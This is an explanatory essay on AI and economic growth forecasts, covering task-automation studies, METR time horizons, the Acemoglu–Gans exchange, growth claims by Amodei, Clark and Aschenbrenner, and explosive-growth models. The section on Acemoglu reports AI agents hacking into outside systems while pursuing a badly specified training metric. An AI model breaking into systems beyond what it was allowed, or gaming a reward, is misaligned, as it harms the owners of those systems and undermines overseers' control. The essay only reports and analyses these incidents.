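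Levy and Murnane were right that nobody would write down the rules, but they wrongly assumed that a computer needs them. Engineers could train a system on examples instead. Autor returned to the subject in 2014 and named machine learning as one way around the problem, though he was cautious about how far it would go. The 2003 paper was much more accurate about jobs than about technology, because people still drive nearly all trucks more than twenty years later.

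At a workshop in Oxford in 2013, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne and other machine-learning researchers labelled the 70 occupations they felt most confident about according to whether computers could do all of the job's tasks, given enough data. Frey and Osborne then used an algorithm to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations, based on these labels and O*NET data on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each job requires. They concluded that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

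Under this approach, people with technical knowledge answered the technical question, but the results do not look much better. Frey and Osborne gave writers, software developers and mathematicians a risk of automation of about 4 or 5 percent. Ten years later, Eloundou and colleagues found that jobs that depend on writing and programming were among the most exposed to language models.

Svanberg and colleagues also checked how well various scores predicted which US occupations had a high risk of unemployment between 2010 and 2020. Frey and Osborne's score explained 0.1 percent of the variation. Melanie Arntz and fellow labour economists revised that score to account for differences in what people with the same job title do, and their version explained 10.7 percent. The test is harsh because Frey and Osborne were estimating what computers could eventually do, but the improvement came from better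 knowledge of jobs, with no new information about AI.

The record is weak evidence that economists would forecast AI well if they asked the right people, because the machine-learning researchers of 2013 did not foresee language models either.

### What AI could do by late 2026

METR measures a model's capability by giving it tasks that skilled people have also done. The model's "time horizon" is how long those people take on tasks that the model completes half of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, mostly on software tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year.

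METR's earlier figures were 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 4 or 5 minutes for the first GPT-4. The test tasks have changed since then, so comparisons are rough, but 27 hours is about 2,700 times as long as 36 seconds. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* traces a speed-up in several capability measures to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The first one came out in September 2024, after Acemoglu circulated his draft and Aghion and Bunel published their estimate.

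This makes it very hard to defend the 2023 ratings as a description of what AI can do now. But a longer time horizon does not imply a particular exposure share or labour saving.

One is reliability. In February 2026 the best model METR had tested had a horizon of 14 and a half hours at a 50 percent success rate, but only about one hour at 80 percent. A 50 percent success rate may be enough for a firm that can check results cheaply, but one that can't check them would need a rate well above 80 percent for most purposes.

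Progress also differs between kinds of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, but this is much harder when success is vague or takes months to show. Acemoglu makes much the same distinction between tasks that are easy and hard for AI to learn, and METR's results support it. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on the hard-to-score tasks too, so the results do not support treating the distinction as fixed.

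Tasks inside companies are also messier than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is large for anyone who wants to apply METR's numbers to real work, though it is much smaller than the improvement since GPT-3.5.

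All of these figures measure ability. Frey (2026), the economist behind the 2013 study, argues that companies will need audit trails, proof of where claims come from and clear standards of due diligence before AI agents can change code, move money and file paperwork. He expects AI's potential to remain limited until regulators, insurers and courts catch up. If he is right, an economist with badly outdated estimates of what AI can do could still forecast the next few years fairly well, much as the 2003 paper was right about truck drivers.

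### Acemoglu and Gans on distorted intelligence

By the autumn of 2026 Acemoglu was arguing more directly about AI itself. *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (Acemoglu, 2026) discusses incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside systems. He doubts that these incidents signal approaching superintelligence. He suspects that the agents were pursuing the metric their training had rewarded, which only partly captured what people wanted.

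Acemoglu thinks the debate confuses intelligence with the autonomous pursuit of goals, which plants and insects are also capable of. He describes intelligence as general-purpose and well adapted to its surroundings. He thinks the labs may be building a distorted version of it, "a brittle house of cards" that fails more often as people demand more from it. Agenda Magasin's *Vi har bygget en motor* (2026), a Norwegian translation of the column, introduces it with the image of a car that has an impressive engine, but that nobody has made sure they can steer or stop.

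Joshua Gans, an economist and co-author of *Prediction Machines*, answered a series of questions that Acemoglu posted on Twitter. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) agrees with Acemoglu that somebody always chooses what a model learns to pursue, and that this choice expresses the person's preferences. But he rejects the dichotomy between superintelligence and distorted intelligence, because a system can be both. Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paper clips describes an extremely capable system with a badly specified goal. AI safety researchers have worried about such systems for years.

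Acemoglu and Gans also disagree about what to do. Acemoglu would confine AI to safe domains and treat it more like a man-made pathogen than an everyday tool. Gans objects that this would stop most experimentation and leave the rest to a few organisations. He would rather deal with harms as they appear, as societies do with harms caused by people. He admits to a bias, since such rules would probably stop his AI start-up.

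The exchange contains no growth forecasts, but each position has implications for growth. If AI becomes less dependable as tasks get harder, labour savings will stay small outside the easy tasks, as Acemoglu's forecast assumes. If Gans is right, AI may keep getting more capable, and growth will depend more on how far people trust it and are allowed to use it.

Acemoglu says that models break down under greater demands, which is an empirical claim about machine learning. The time horizons are evidence against its simplest form, since models now complete tasks they could not have done in 2023. The time horizons do not settle the narrower question of whether an agent will break rules while completing a long task, and the hacking incidents suggest that some will. Acemoglu may well be right about the distortion, but that would not mean AI's abilities are about to level off.

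### Does economics training mislead people about AI?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that learning economics makes people worse at thinking about future AI. He is talking about AGI in a demanding sense, AI that can found and run companies, do research and learn new skills without help. He makes four claims:

- Economists sort inputs into labour and capital, and they think of capital as something that sits idle until people use it. AGI would be a machine, but it could find work for itself and adapt to a new job the way a skilled immigrant does.
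- Courses teach students to expect markets to settle at an equilibrium. Economists know that a growing population need not make labour less valuable, and also that manufactured goods get cheaper as firms make more of them. AGI would be labour that factories can manufacture, so both lessons would apply at once and production could keep expanding at enormous speed.
- GDP growth is a poor guide to how much AGI would change the world, and economists are used to judging technologies by it.
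- Courses concentrate on trade that benefits both sides. They pay little attention to the possibility that a much stronger party will simply take what it wants.

The first two claims matter most for growth forecasts. For example, it is much safer to assume slow diffusion for equipment than for a system that can integrate itself into a firm.

Some economists who responded to Byrnes agreed with him. One professor wrote that his colleagues tend to assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool in people's hands. Others thought he was criticising particular economists rather than economics as a field, which has concepts such as human capital for inputs that fit neither category neatly. They also pointed out that supply and demand can balance at every moment while prices and quantities keep changing, so equilibrium does not rule out rapid growth.

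The most important reply was that economists and AI researchers differ mainly in what they expect AI to be able to do. On this view, economists don't model AI that starts companies or seizes power because they don't think it will be able to, and their training would serve them well enough if they thought it could. Another reader noted that most academics doubt superintelligence will arrive within a decade, so economics courses are unlikely to be the cause of economists' doubts.

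Byrnes agreed that many computer scientists and neuroscientists make the same mistake. He did not object to economists who consider AGI and conclude that it is far off, as long as they admit that they are siding with one group of AI experts against another on a technical question outside their own expertise. This is very close to Ballantyne's complaint about trespassing. Byrnes mainly criticized economists who, in his view, overlook AGI because it contradicts everything they have learned about how economies behave.

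Byrnes relies on conversations with economists and on their published work, so it is hard to tell whether training caused the blind spot or these economists just share a view of AI. Korinek and Jones have the same training and readily model an economy in which machines do all the work. That suggests expectations about capability matter more than training, although training may well affect which possibilities an economist takes seriously. Ferguson (2026), in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don’t Get It*, also accuses mainstream economists of "tunnel vision", but he considers today's technologists overly optimistic.

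### Mistakes and deliberate choices

One way to tell a technical mistake from a deliberate choice is to ask whether an AI researcher could have changed the economist's number by explaining how the technology works.

Acemoglu's use of the 23 percent figure probably came from missing technical knowledge. The figure is low because each firm pays to develop its own vision system, and anyone who sells language models could have explained that most customers don't have to develop their own. Acemoglu had few alternatives because nobody had a comparable cost study for language. But Svanberg and colleagues had already published the 49 and 88 percent cases, and a forecast that used them as a range would have been much more informative. The 2003 and 2004 claims about driving also came from missing technical knowledge, though most computer scientists of the time could not have supplied it.

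The labour saving is different, since Acemoglu and his critics all knew that better models would follow GPT-3.5. He used the experiments because they measured real gains, and knowing more about machine learning would not have given him measurements for models that did not yet exist.

He also deliberately left out new tasks, work that becomes possible only because of AI. One reason, according to the passage Marginal Revolution quotes, is that such tasks are hard to measure and do not appear in the exposure ratings or the vision study. His more important reason is that he does not think the industry is concentrating on them. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but excludes the most important ones at the start. This dispute is mostly about what a forecast should include, but what the industry is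 working on is a factual question that AI researchers are better placed to answer.

The mistakes have a limited effect on the forecast. If one doubles the exposed share to 40 percent, as Arnon's reading of the ratings implies, and replaces 23 percent with 49 or 88 percent, Acemoglu's method gives about 0.3 or 0.5 percentage points of growth a year instead of 0.07. His forecast would then be in the middle of the economists' range but still far below the AI researchers' forecasts.

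The choice to rely on present evidence probably matters more, and it was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now. A forecaster who counts only what AI has already done has to revise the forecast as AI does more. When Acemoglu published his paper in 2025, he had changed only one of the four inputs since the draft, labour's share of costs.

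## What AI researchers claim about growth and how they reason

Economists could check Acemoglu's forecast one input at a time because he published his calculation. Epoch AI also published a full model, but the most quoted high figures come from essays, interviews and a tweet, and readers have to piece together the reasoning.

### Who claims what

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas collect several of these claims in their September 2026 essay *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Dario Amodei's figure of 10 to 15 percent a year dates from February 2026. A day later, he said 10 to 20 percent in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He attributed that range to one of his earlier essays, as he had the month before in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei 2026).

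The earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei 2024), makes a narrower claim. It suggests that developing countries could grow by 20 percent a year in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026. He calls this growth rate a dream scenario that won't happen by default. Half of it would come from AI helping governments make economic decisions, and his precedent for this half is several East Asian economies that grew by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century. The other half would come from the spread of new technology.

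By August 2025 the figure was no longer limited to poor countries. In Collison's *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025), the interviewer attributes to Amodei the idea that 10 percent growth is possible, without saying where. The East Asian economies grew so fast partly by adopting methods that richer countries had already developed. The United States has nobody to catch up with, so East Asia's growth gives little support to the later figure.

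Leopold Aschenbrenner's figure of 30 percent growth and beyond comes from his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* and refers to the decade ahead. In a 2026 tweet that Elon Musk endorsed, Sholto Douglas wrote of economic doublings in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean one doubling a year, but the words they quote don't specify how often the economy would double. Two doublings over the decade would require growth of about 15 percent a year, and ten would require 100 percent.

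Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given both low and high figures for growth. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him to forecast US growth ten years out, and he gave 3 percent as his bear case and 5 percent as his bull case. In October 2026 he said at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030.

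| Claim | Growth a year | Place and period | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | 30% and beyond | The decade ahead | Possibility |
| Amodei, October 2024 | 20% | Developing countries, 5–10 years after powerful AI | "Dream scenario" |
| Clark, March 2025 | 3–5% | United States, around 2035 | Personal forecast |
| Amodei, February 2026 | 10–15% or 10–20% | No fixed dates | Possibility |
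| Douglas, 2026 | "Doublings" | The 2030s | Advice |
| Clark, October 2026 | About 8% on average, 15% by the end | United States, to 2030 | Extreme scenario of a model |

Of the four, only Douglas is a working AI researcher. Amodei did research in biology, neuroscience and machine learning before running a company, and he describes himself as an informed amateur in economic development. Clark has a background in the humanities and reported for Bloomberg before going into AI policy. Aschenbrenner studied economics, mathematics and statistics, wrote a paper on growth theory, worked on AI safety at OpenAI and then started an investment fund. He probably has the most economics training of the group, and his figure is among the highest. This is only one case, so it is weak evidence against the idea that people make such claims because they have never studied growth.

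Moll and Imas recommend first estimating how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, and one that becomes ten times as large grows by 16.6 percent. If Amodei's 10 to 20 percent lasted for 15 years, the economy would be 4 to 15 times its present size. Aschenbrenner's 30 percent would make it 51 times as large. Moll and Imas bet that most people would give much lower growth rates if asked this way. The exercise is a useful check on whether people mean the growth rates they claim, but a surprising result is not by itself evidence that the growth won't happen.

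### From doing the work to multiplying output

Most of the high claims seem to rest on an inference like this:

1. AI will soon do most cognitive work at least as well as people do.
2. Companies can copy an AI system, so the number of AI workers can grow as fast as the supply of computing. Amodei estimates that the industry's computing capacity roughly triples each year.
3. More workers produce more output, so output can grow about as fast as the AI workforce.
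4. Some of the extra output pays for more computing and better AI, and the cycle repeats.

Growth theorists have formal models in which the third and fourth steps hold under explicit assumptions, which the informal version of the argument usually omits.

It leaves out prices, for example. Suppose a contract costs $1,000 to draft and a city's businesses buy 1,000 of them a day, for $1 million. AI cuts the price to $1, and businesses now buy 100,000 a day. The number of contracts has risen a hundredfold, but spending on them has fallen by 90 percent. Real GDP adjusts for price changes, so it will record some of this gain. But it weights each product's growth by its share of spending, so a second hundredfold rise in contracts will count for much less than the first.

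This reasoning also leaves out demand. Businesses may not want a hundred times as many contracts, however cheap they become, and they may spend what they save on things that AI has not made cheaper. Other inputs stay scarce. A house needs land, timber and a building permit as well as an architect's drawings. Investment also takes time. Amodei says that a data centre takes a year or two to build, and the power stations, factories and robots that would let AI do physical work would take time too.

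Patel put a more careful version of the inference to Amodei, based on wages. Employers pay people something like $50 trillion a year, he said, even though hiring is a hassle. An AI system could read all of a company's messages in minutes, and the company could copy a system it had already vetted, so firms should find it easier to take on AI than staff. Patel suspects that people blame slow diffusion when the real problem is that AI cannot yet do the job.

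This is a good argument about diffusion, and economists who expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity should answer it. It gives much less support to claims about growth. Fifty trillion dollars is a little under half of world output, so saving all of it would be an enormous gain, but the world could make that saving only once. Acemoglu's formula has the same kind of ceiling, at 53.5 percent. Sustained growth of 30 percent a year requires AI workers to produce many times what people produce today, and then demand and scarce inputs matter again.

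Aschenbrenner acknowledges that regulation might require human doctors and lawyers long after AI is better at their jobs, and that society may resist the pace of change. He treats these as barriers that people create and can remove, and expects an "industrial explosion" wherever they remove them. He also thinks his figure follows fairly directly from economists' own models of growth. It does follow from some of them, so the dispute becomes whether those models' assumptions are realistic.

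### Amodei on what limits intelligence

Amodei goes further than the others in asking what would hold AI back. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he borrows the economic idea of the marginal return to an input, which is how much one more unit of it adds. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much when it has run out of planes. He proposes asking in the same way how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. Cowen quotes this passage in his Marginal Revolution post *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024).

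Amodei lists five things that limit what more intelligence can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict much further ahead.
- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
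- Physical laws set limits that nobody can get around.

He expects these limits to be tight at first and to loosen later as AI finds ways around some of them, perhaps by designing experiments that need no live animals. He thinks AI will help build better AI, but that other factors will make the effect smaller than people might imagine.

He then applies the list to biology, where he has worked, and makes an argument that a biologist could check. A small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive most of the progress, and he argues that many of them could have come years earlier. He guesses from this that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments must wait for the results of others.

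Amodei's argument about growth is much less detailed. He says in the same essay that he is less confident about AI's effect on the economy than about its ability to invent things, because an economy involves so many human constraints and so much complexity. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he calls much faster growth "almost guaranteed" and lists advances in research, medicine, manufacturing, supply chains and finance. He does not estimate what share of the economy each of these affects or how much cheaper its products will become, and he gives no calculation for growth of 10 or 20 percent.

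Amodei's list of limits includes scarce inputs and time but omits prices and demand. The omission matters a lot even in his best example, curing disease. People would gain enormously if AI cured most diseases, but a cheap cure that replaces years of expensive treatment can reduce measured spending on health. Amodei expects such cures to create an enormous "consumer surplus", the economists' term for benefits beyond what people pay, and GDP leaves most of that out. So even if his forecast for biology is right, we could learn little from it about GDP growth.

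In a later interview with Patel, he describes fast exponential growth in what AI can do, followed by a second exponential as it spreads through the economy. Large companies adopt Anthropic's coding tool months later than start-ups do, because lawyers and security staff have to approve it and managers have to explain it to thousands of developers. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

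Amodei says he is less sure of the economics than of the technology, and he acts on that uncertainty. His hunch is that AI matching "a country of geniuses" is one to three years away, but he thinks trillions of dollars in revenue could take another one or two years, or conceivably five. Anthropic has to order computing capacity a year or two ahead, and he says a company could go bankrupt if it bought for the fastest case and demand came a year late. So he buys less capacity than his expectations about the technology alone would justify.

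François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI's abilities, doubts that intelligence can keep growing usefully. Noahpinion, an economics blog, quotes him comparing it to making a ball rounder, where further improvement hardly matters once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. Chollet thinks machines still have some room to improve on people, so his view is compatible with a large one-time gain but harder to reconcile with growth that keeps speeding up because AI keeps getting smarter.

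### Clark's 44 trillion dollars

Clark's figure comes from one of Anthropic's own economic models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026). It matches the extreme scenario in a paper by Korinek and colleagues, published by the Anthropic Institute, which Clark leads. 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the speech, gives the arithmetic. Without an extra boost from AI, the US economy would grow by about 2 percent a year and reach $33.5 trillion in 2030. The extreme scenario adds 32.4 percent, for a total of $44.4 trillion.

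All of these amounts are in 2025 prices, so the growth is after inflation. A path that reaches $33.5 trillion at 2 percent a year starts from about $30.3 trillion in 2025, which is consistent with the "over $30 trillion" in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*. The implied average growth rate is:

$$\left(\frac{44.4}{30.3}\right)^{1/5} - 1 \approx 7.9\%$$

If growth stays ordinary until 2026, leaving only four years for the acceleration, it averages about 9.4 percent a year over those four years. Growth starts lower and reaches 15.4 percent around 2030. If the $44.4 trillion were in 2030 prices and inflation were 2 percent, the five-year average would be only 5.8 percent.

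News reports have misstated the figure. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) describes the increase as nearly a doubling, but it is about 47 percent, and part of that growth would happen without AI. 新智元 at one point treats 15.4 percent, the growth rate at the end of the period, as the total AI adds to GDP.

Clark's 5 percent figure in 2025 was his own view of growth a decade ahead. The 15 percent he cited in 2026 came from the most extreme of three scenarios, so it doesn't show that he raised his forecast. Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic isn't saying which scenario is more likely.

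However, Clark did present the figure as more than a remote possibility. He admitted it sounds "very outlandish" but said it follows from the technology "continuing to get better". That claim is too strong, because AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work in all three scenarios, and GDP reaches only $34.1 trillion in the modest one. The $44 trillion also depends on how fast AI improves, how widely firms use it and how much they gain from it.

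He added that if GDP grew this much, economic doctrine suggests that "new industries and inventions would need to have been created". He is reasoning backwards, from the growth to the industries it would require. To support the forecast, he would first have to show that those industries are likely to appear.

Clark's reasoning in 2025 was better economics. He expected a part of the economy to grow incredibly fast, but from a small base, while large sectors such as healthcare stayed slow. He said he would be proved wrong if AI raised production in the physical world at a surprisingly high rate, for instance by automating and building factories. He doubted this would happen because AI developers had repeatedly run into thousands of small problems when they moved into the physical world, as they did with self-driving cars. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030*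 (2026) reports that he now points to AI systems that increasingly operate laboratory equipment by themselves. This is relevant to his condition, but it is still far from automated factories across the economy.

### Computer scientists who expect ordinary growth

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, expects AI to leave the growth rate about where it is. He told Patel in October 2025 that he had looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones in GDP data and couldn't find them. In his view, these technologies spread so gradually that their effects blended into the same 2 percent trend, and he expects the same of AI, which he sees as a continuation of centuries of automation.

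Patel objected that AGI would replace labour rather than help workers as earlier technologies had, and that the industrial revolution did raise the growth rate. Karpathy replied that Patel was assuming a sudden jump, and that he saw no precedent for one. He drew on his five years at Tesla, where a self-driving demonstration came early but each further step in reliability, from 90 percent to 99 and then to 99.9, took about as much work as the one before.

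Karpathy knows a great deal about reliability, but GDP is outside his field, and his claim about it isn't quite right. The effect of computers is visible in US productivity growth during the digital boom of 1996 to 2007. A steady trend also doesn't show what a technology contributed, because growth might have slowed without it. Still, many economists reach a similar conclusion, and the long-run record supports it.

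Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI methods can advance very fast while the reorganisation of work around them still takes decades, because people and institutions set its pace. They treat inventing methods, developing products, deciding to use them, and reorganising work as separate stages. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect AI to be important.

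One of their examples is a tool that US hospitals used to predict sepsis. It performed well in its developer's tests, but an outside evaluation found that it missed about two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use for an early warning. Because of cases like this, they expect people to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous.

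Narayanan and Kapoor rely on economic historians for much of this, including the work on how long factories took to reorganise around electric motors. This makes them more careful than most people writing outside their field, but they still have to judge whether the history applies to AI. Amodei disputes that it does. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he argues that if established companies are slow to adopt AI, start-ups will either help them or take their customers. Knowledge of machine learning alone can't settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on how easily new firms can enter an industry, which varies between, say, advertising and hospitals.

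### Why insiders might overestimate

Moll and Imas are extremely bullish about AI and think the explosion in capabilities has already begun. But they regard growth above 10 percent as extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 percent as a much more reasonable baseline, because double-digit growth would require several economic conditions to hold together. They suggest that others expect much more growth because people generalise from their own surroundings, have motives to believe in high growth, and find the mathematics of growth theory seductive. Moll and Imas consider the first reason the main one.

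It fits some of what Amodei says. When Patel asked him how fast AI would spread, he pointed to Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing to roughly $10 billion in three years. When Patel raised the trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI, Amodei answered that the gains within Anthropic were "really unambiguous". An AI company is an unusual workplace, full of programmers who know the tools well, and its revenue is a poor measure of what its customers gain. Even $1 trillion of revenue would be about a thirtieth of US output.

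But Amodei and Clark both know that their surroundings are unusual. Amodei said that the revenue curve could not continue forever because "the GDP is only so large", and he worries that growth could reach 50 percent in Silicon Valley and places socially connected to it while staying close to its present rate elsewhere. Clark has written in his newsletter, Import AI, about a study which found that the US "AI economy" was growing by 2,000 percent a year and tried to explain why this is so hard to see in GDP.

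People's surroundings can also push them towards low forecasts. Karpathy learned from his experience with self-driving cars that the last few percent of reliability take years, and Clark used the same example to defend his forecast of 3 to 5 percent growth. Clark, who was then at Anthropic, said many of his colleagues would call him an unrealistic pessimist. People in similar surroundings can reach opposite conclusions, depending on which part of those surroundings they think the rest of the economy resembles.

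Clark's account of his record suggests another way experience could mislead insiders. He told Cowen that he had consistently underestimated AI progress and had changed his outlook "through repeated beatings over the head", and he wondered whether his growth forecast of 3 to 5 percent was another underestimate. Someone who has repeatedly underestimated AI progress can reasonably expect more from the next model. But if they raise their growth forecast by the same amount, they are applying a lesson about machine learning to hospitals, house building and consumer demand, where they may never have been too cautious.

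Some of the people making these claims have financial motives. Aschenbrenner runs a fund that invests in AI, and Musk owns much of an AI company. When Clark spoke in Bangkok, Anthropic was preparing to go public, with the listing expected in November, according to 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026). The reported estimate of its valuation had just fallen from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion. A company valued that highly benefits if investors believe in a $44 trillion economy.

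Motivated reasoning explains the differences between these people less well. Clark already had a stake in Anthropic when he predicted growth of 3 to 5 percent. Amodei wrote in 2024 that he had mostly avoided talking about AI's benefits, partly because he did not want to sound like a propagandist. Anthropic also published the modest scenario next to the extreme one. Sceptics have reputations to protect too. Narayanan and Kapoor had written the book *AI Snake Oil* before their essay. A financial interest is a good reason to check a forecast more carefully, but it doesn't show which step of the argument is wrong.

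The explanation that AI researchers are drawn to growth mathematics clearly fits only Aschenbrenner, who knew the models and cited them. Amodei's essays contain no growth model, and his 10 percent figure for AI-guided policy comes from a historical comparison. Clark relied on a model in 2026, but professional economists built it, and it produces ordinary growth when they enter modest assumptions about AI. Douglas's single tweet contains too little reasoning to test any of the three explanations.

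## Models in which automation makes growth explode

Aschenbrenner cited economists' models to support his figure of 30 percent growth. The models use a few short equations, so anyone with a calculator can check how much automation, saving and research that growth would require.

### Growth with a fixed number of workers

Most growth models start from an equation for how an economy produces its output:

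$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

*Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labour, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent and nothing else changes. Economists usually set it at about one third.

With α at one third, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only 26 percent. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021) illustrates these diminishing returns with laptops. Giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who needed them most would raise output. After ten billion, another billion would make little difference, because nobody would be left to use them.

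These diminishing returns eventually stop growth. Each year people save and invest a fraction *s* of output, while a fraction δ of the capital wears out, so capital grows at the rate *s* × *Y*/*K* − δ. As capital accumulates, *Y*/*K* falls, until new investment only replaces what wears out. Suppose people save 25 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and output starts at a third of capital, roughly as in the United States today. Output can rise by a total of 29 percent before growth stops. Any further growth has to come from more workers or better technology.

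### When machines can do all the work

Now suppose that AI and robots can do everything workers do. Building more machines then also adds workers, so doubling capital doubles output. In the equation, α becomes 1, labour drops out, and *Y* = *AK*. Output per unit of capital no longer falls as capital accumulates, and the economy can keep growing at the same rate without any new technology:

$$g = s \times \frac{Y}{K} - \delta$$

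With the numbers above, growth is 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or about 3 percent a year, close to the world economy's average since 1900. An economy that needed no workers could therefore grow no faster than the world does now. If a year's output equalled the whole capital stock, growth would be 0.25 × 1 − 0.05, or 20 percent. To reach 30 percent, output would have to be 1.4 times capital, so the average machine would have to produce output worth its own price in under nine months.

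Full automation alone is not enough for explosive growth. If annual output stayed at a third of the capital stock, growth could not reach 30 percent a year even if people saved everything they produced.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, get their 18 percent from this kind of model. Once AI has automated all work, output in their scenario is half of capital, 10 percent of capital wears out each year, and households save 56 percent of output:

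$$0.56 \times 0.5 - 0.10 = 0.18$$

If households saved 25 percent instead, the same fully automated economy would grow by 2.5 percent a year.

In Korinek and Suh's model, the 56 percent saving rate follows from an assumption about how patient households are. When machines no longer need workers, investing more does not reduce the return on investment, so households invest much more. With the paper's parameters, output is already 0.46 of capital before the extra automation begins, so nearly all of the faster growth comes from extra saving. Knowing more about AI would not show whether real households would save more than half of their income, because that depends on economic behaviour.

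The 18 percent also comes from one of several scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year and output grows by about 2 percent. Korinek and Suh show that growth can stop, even with full automation, if production needs something in fixed supply, such as a mineral, and technology does not improve.

### What an AI worker would cost

The output a unit of capital can produce after automation depends on the cost of replacing a worker. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) roughly estimated this cost at about $15,000 per AI worker, based on hardware prices at the time and a best guess that the human brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> computer operations a second. They calculated that if such a system could do the job of an average American worker, growth would exceed 30 percent even with no new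 technology, as long as people saved at least 20 percent of output.

The result is very sensitive to the estimate of how many operations the brain does. If the brain does ten times as many, which is also within the range of expert estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000, and under the formula growth reaches 30 percent only if people save all their income. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate a tenfold difference in cost would disappear in less than a decade.

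The estimate leaves out the cost of robots, although Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000. It also leaves out the rise in chip prices if everybody tried to buy AI workers at once. Economists can say something about that price rise, but they have to rely on neuroscientists and engineers for most of the other numbers.

### Adding idea feedback

The calculations so far hold technology constant. If part of output pays for research, technology improves as the economy grows, and this is where acceleration comes from. A simple version keeps labour fixed and uses two equations, one for output and one for the rate at which researchers add new ideas:

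$$Y = A^{\sigma}K^{\alpha} \qquad\qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = A^{\varphi}\,Y^{\lambda}$$

*A* is now the stock of ideas. The exponents measure how strongly each thing affects the next:

- α is still the percentage rise in output from 1 percent more capital.
- σ is the percentage rise in output from 1 percent more ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu set it at 1.
- λ is the percentage rise in the flow of new ideas from 1 percent more spending on research. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work.
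- φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old ideas help and negative if researchers have already made the easy discoveries. As long as φ is below 1, a constant research budget produces slower and slower percentage growth in ideas.

Suppose output rises by 1 percent. Investment rises with it, and capital eventually becomes 1 percent larger, which adds α percent to output. Spending on research also rises by 1 percent. The growth rate of ideas is *A*<sup>φ−1</sup>*Y*<sup>λ</sup>, so ideas grow faster than before until the stock is λ/(1−φ) percent larger, which adds σλ/(1−φ) percent to output. If the two additions together come to more than the original 1 percent, each round of the loop is larger than the last, and growth accelerates without limit:

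$$\alpha + \frac{\sigma\lambda}{1-\varphi} > 1$$

If the sum is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and growth fades. If it is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady rate.

Taken literally, a sum above 1 means that output becomes infinite on some future date. Davidson replies that every model applies only within limits, and that this one would stop applying by the time the economy approached physical constraints.

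The best-known evidence on the research term comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that ideas are getting harder to find. Their main result, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), is that US research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time just to keep growth constant. Erdil and Besiroglu use the team's estimate of 0.32 for λ/(1−φ), which means ideas grow about a third as fast as research effort.

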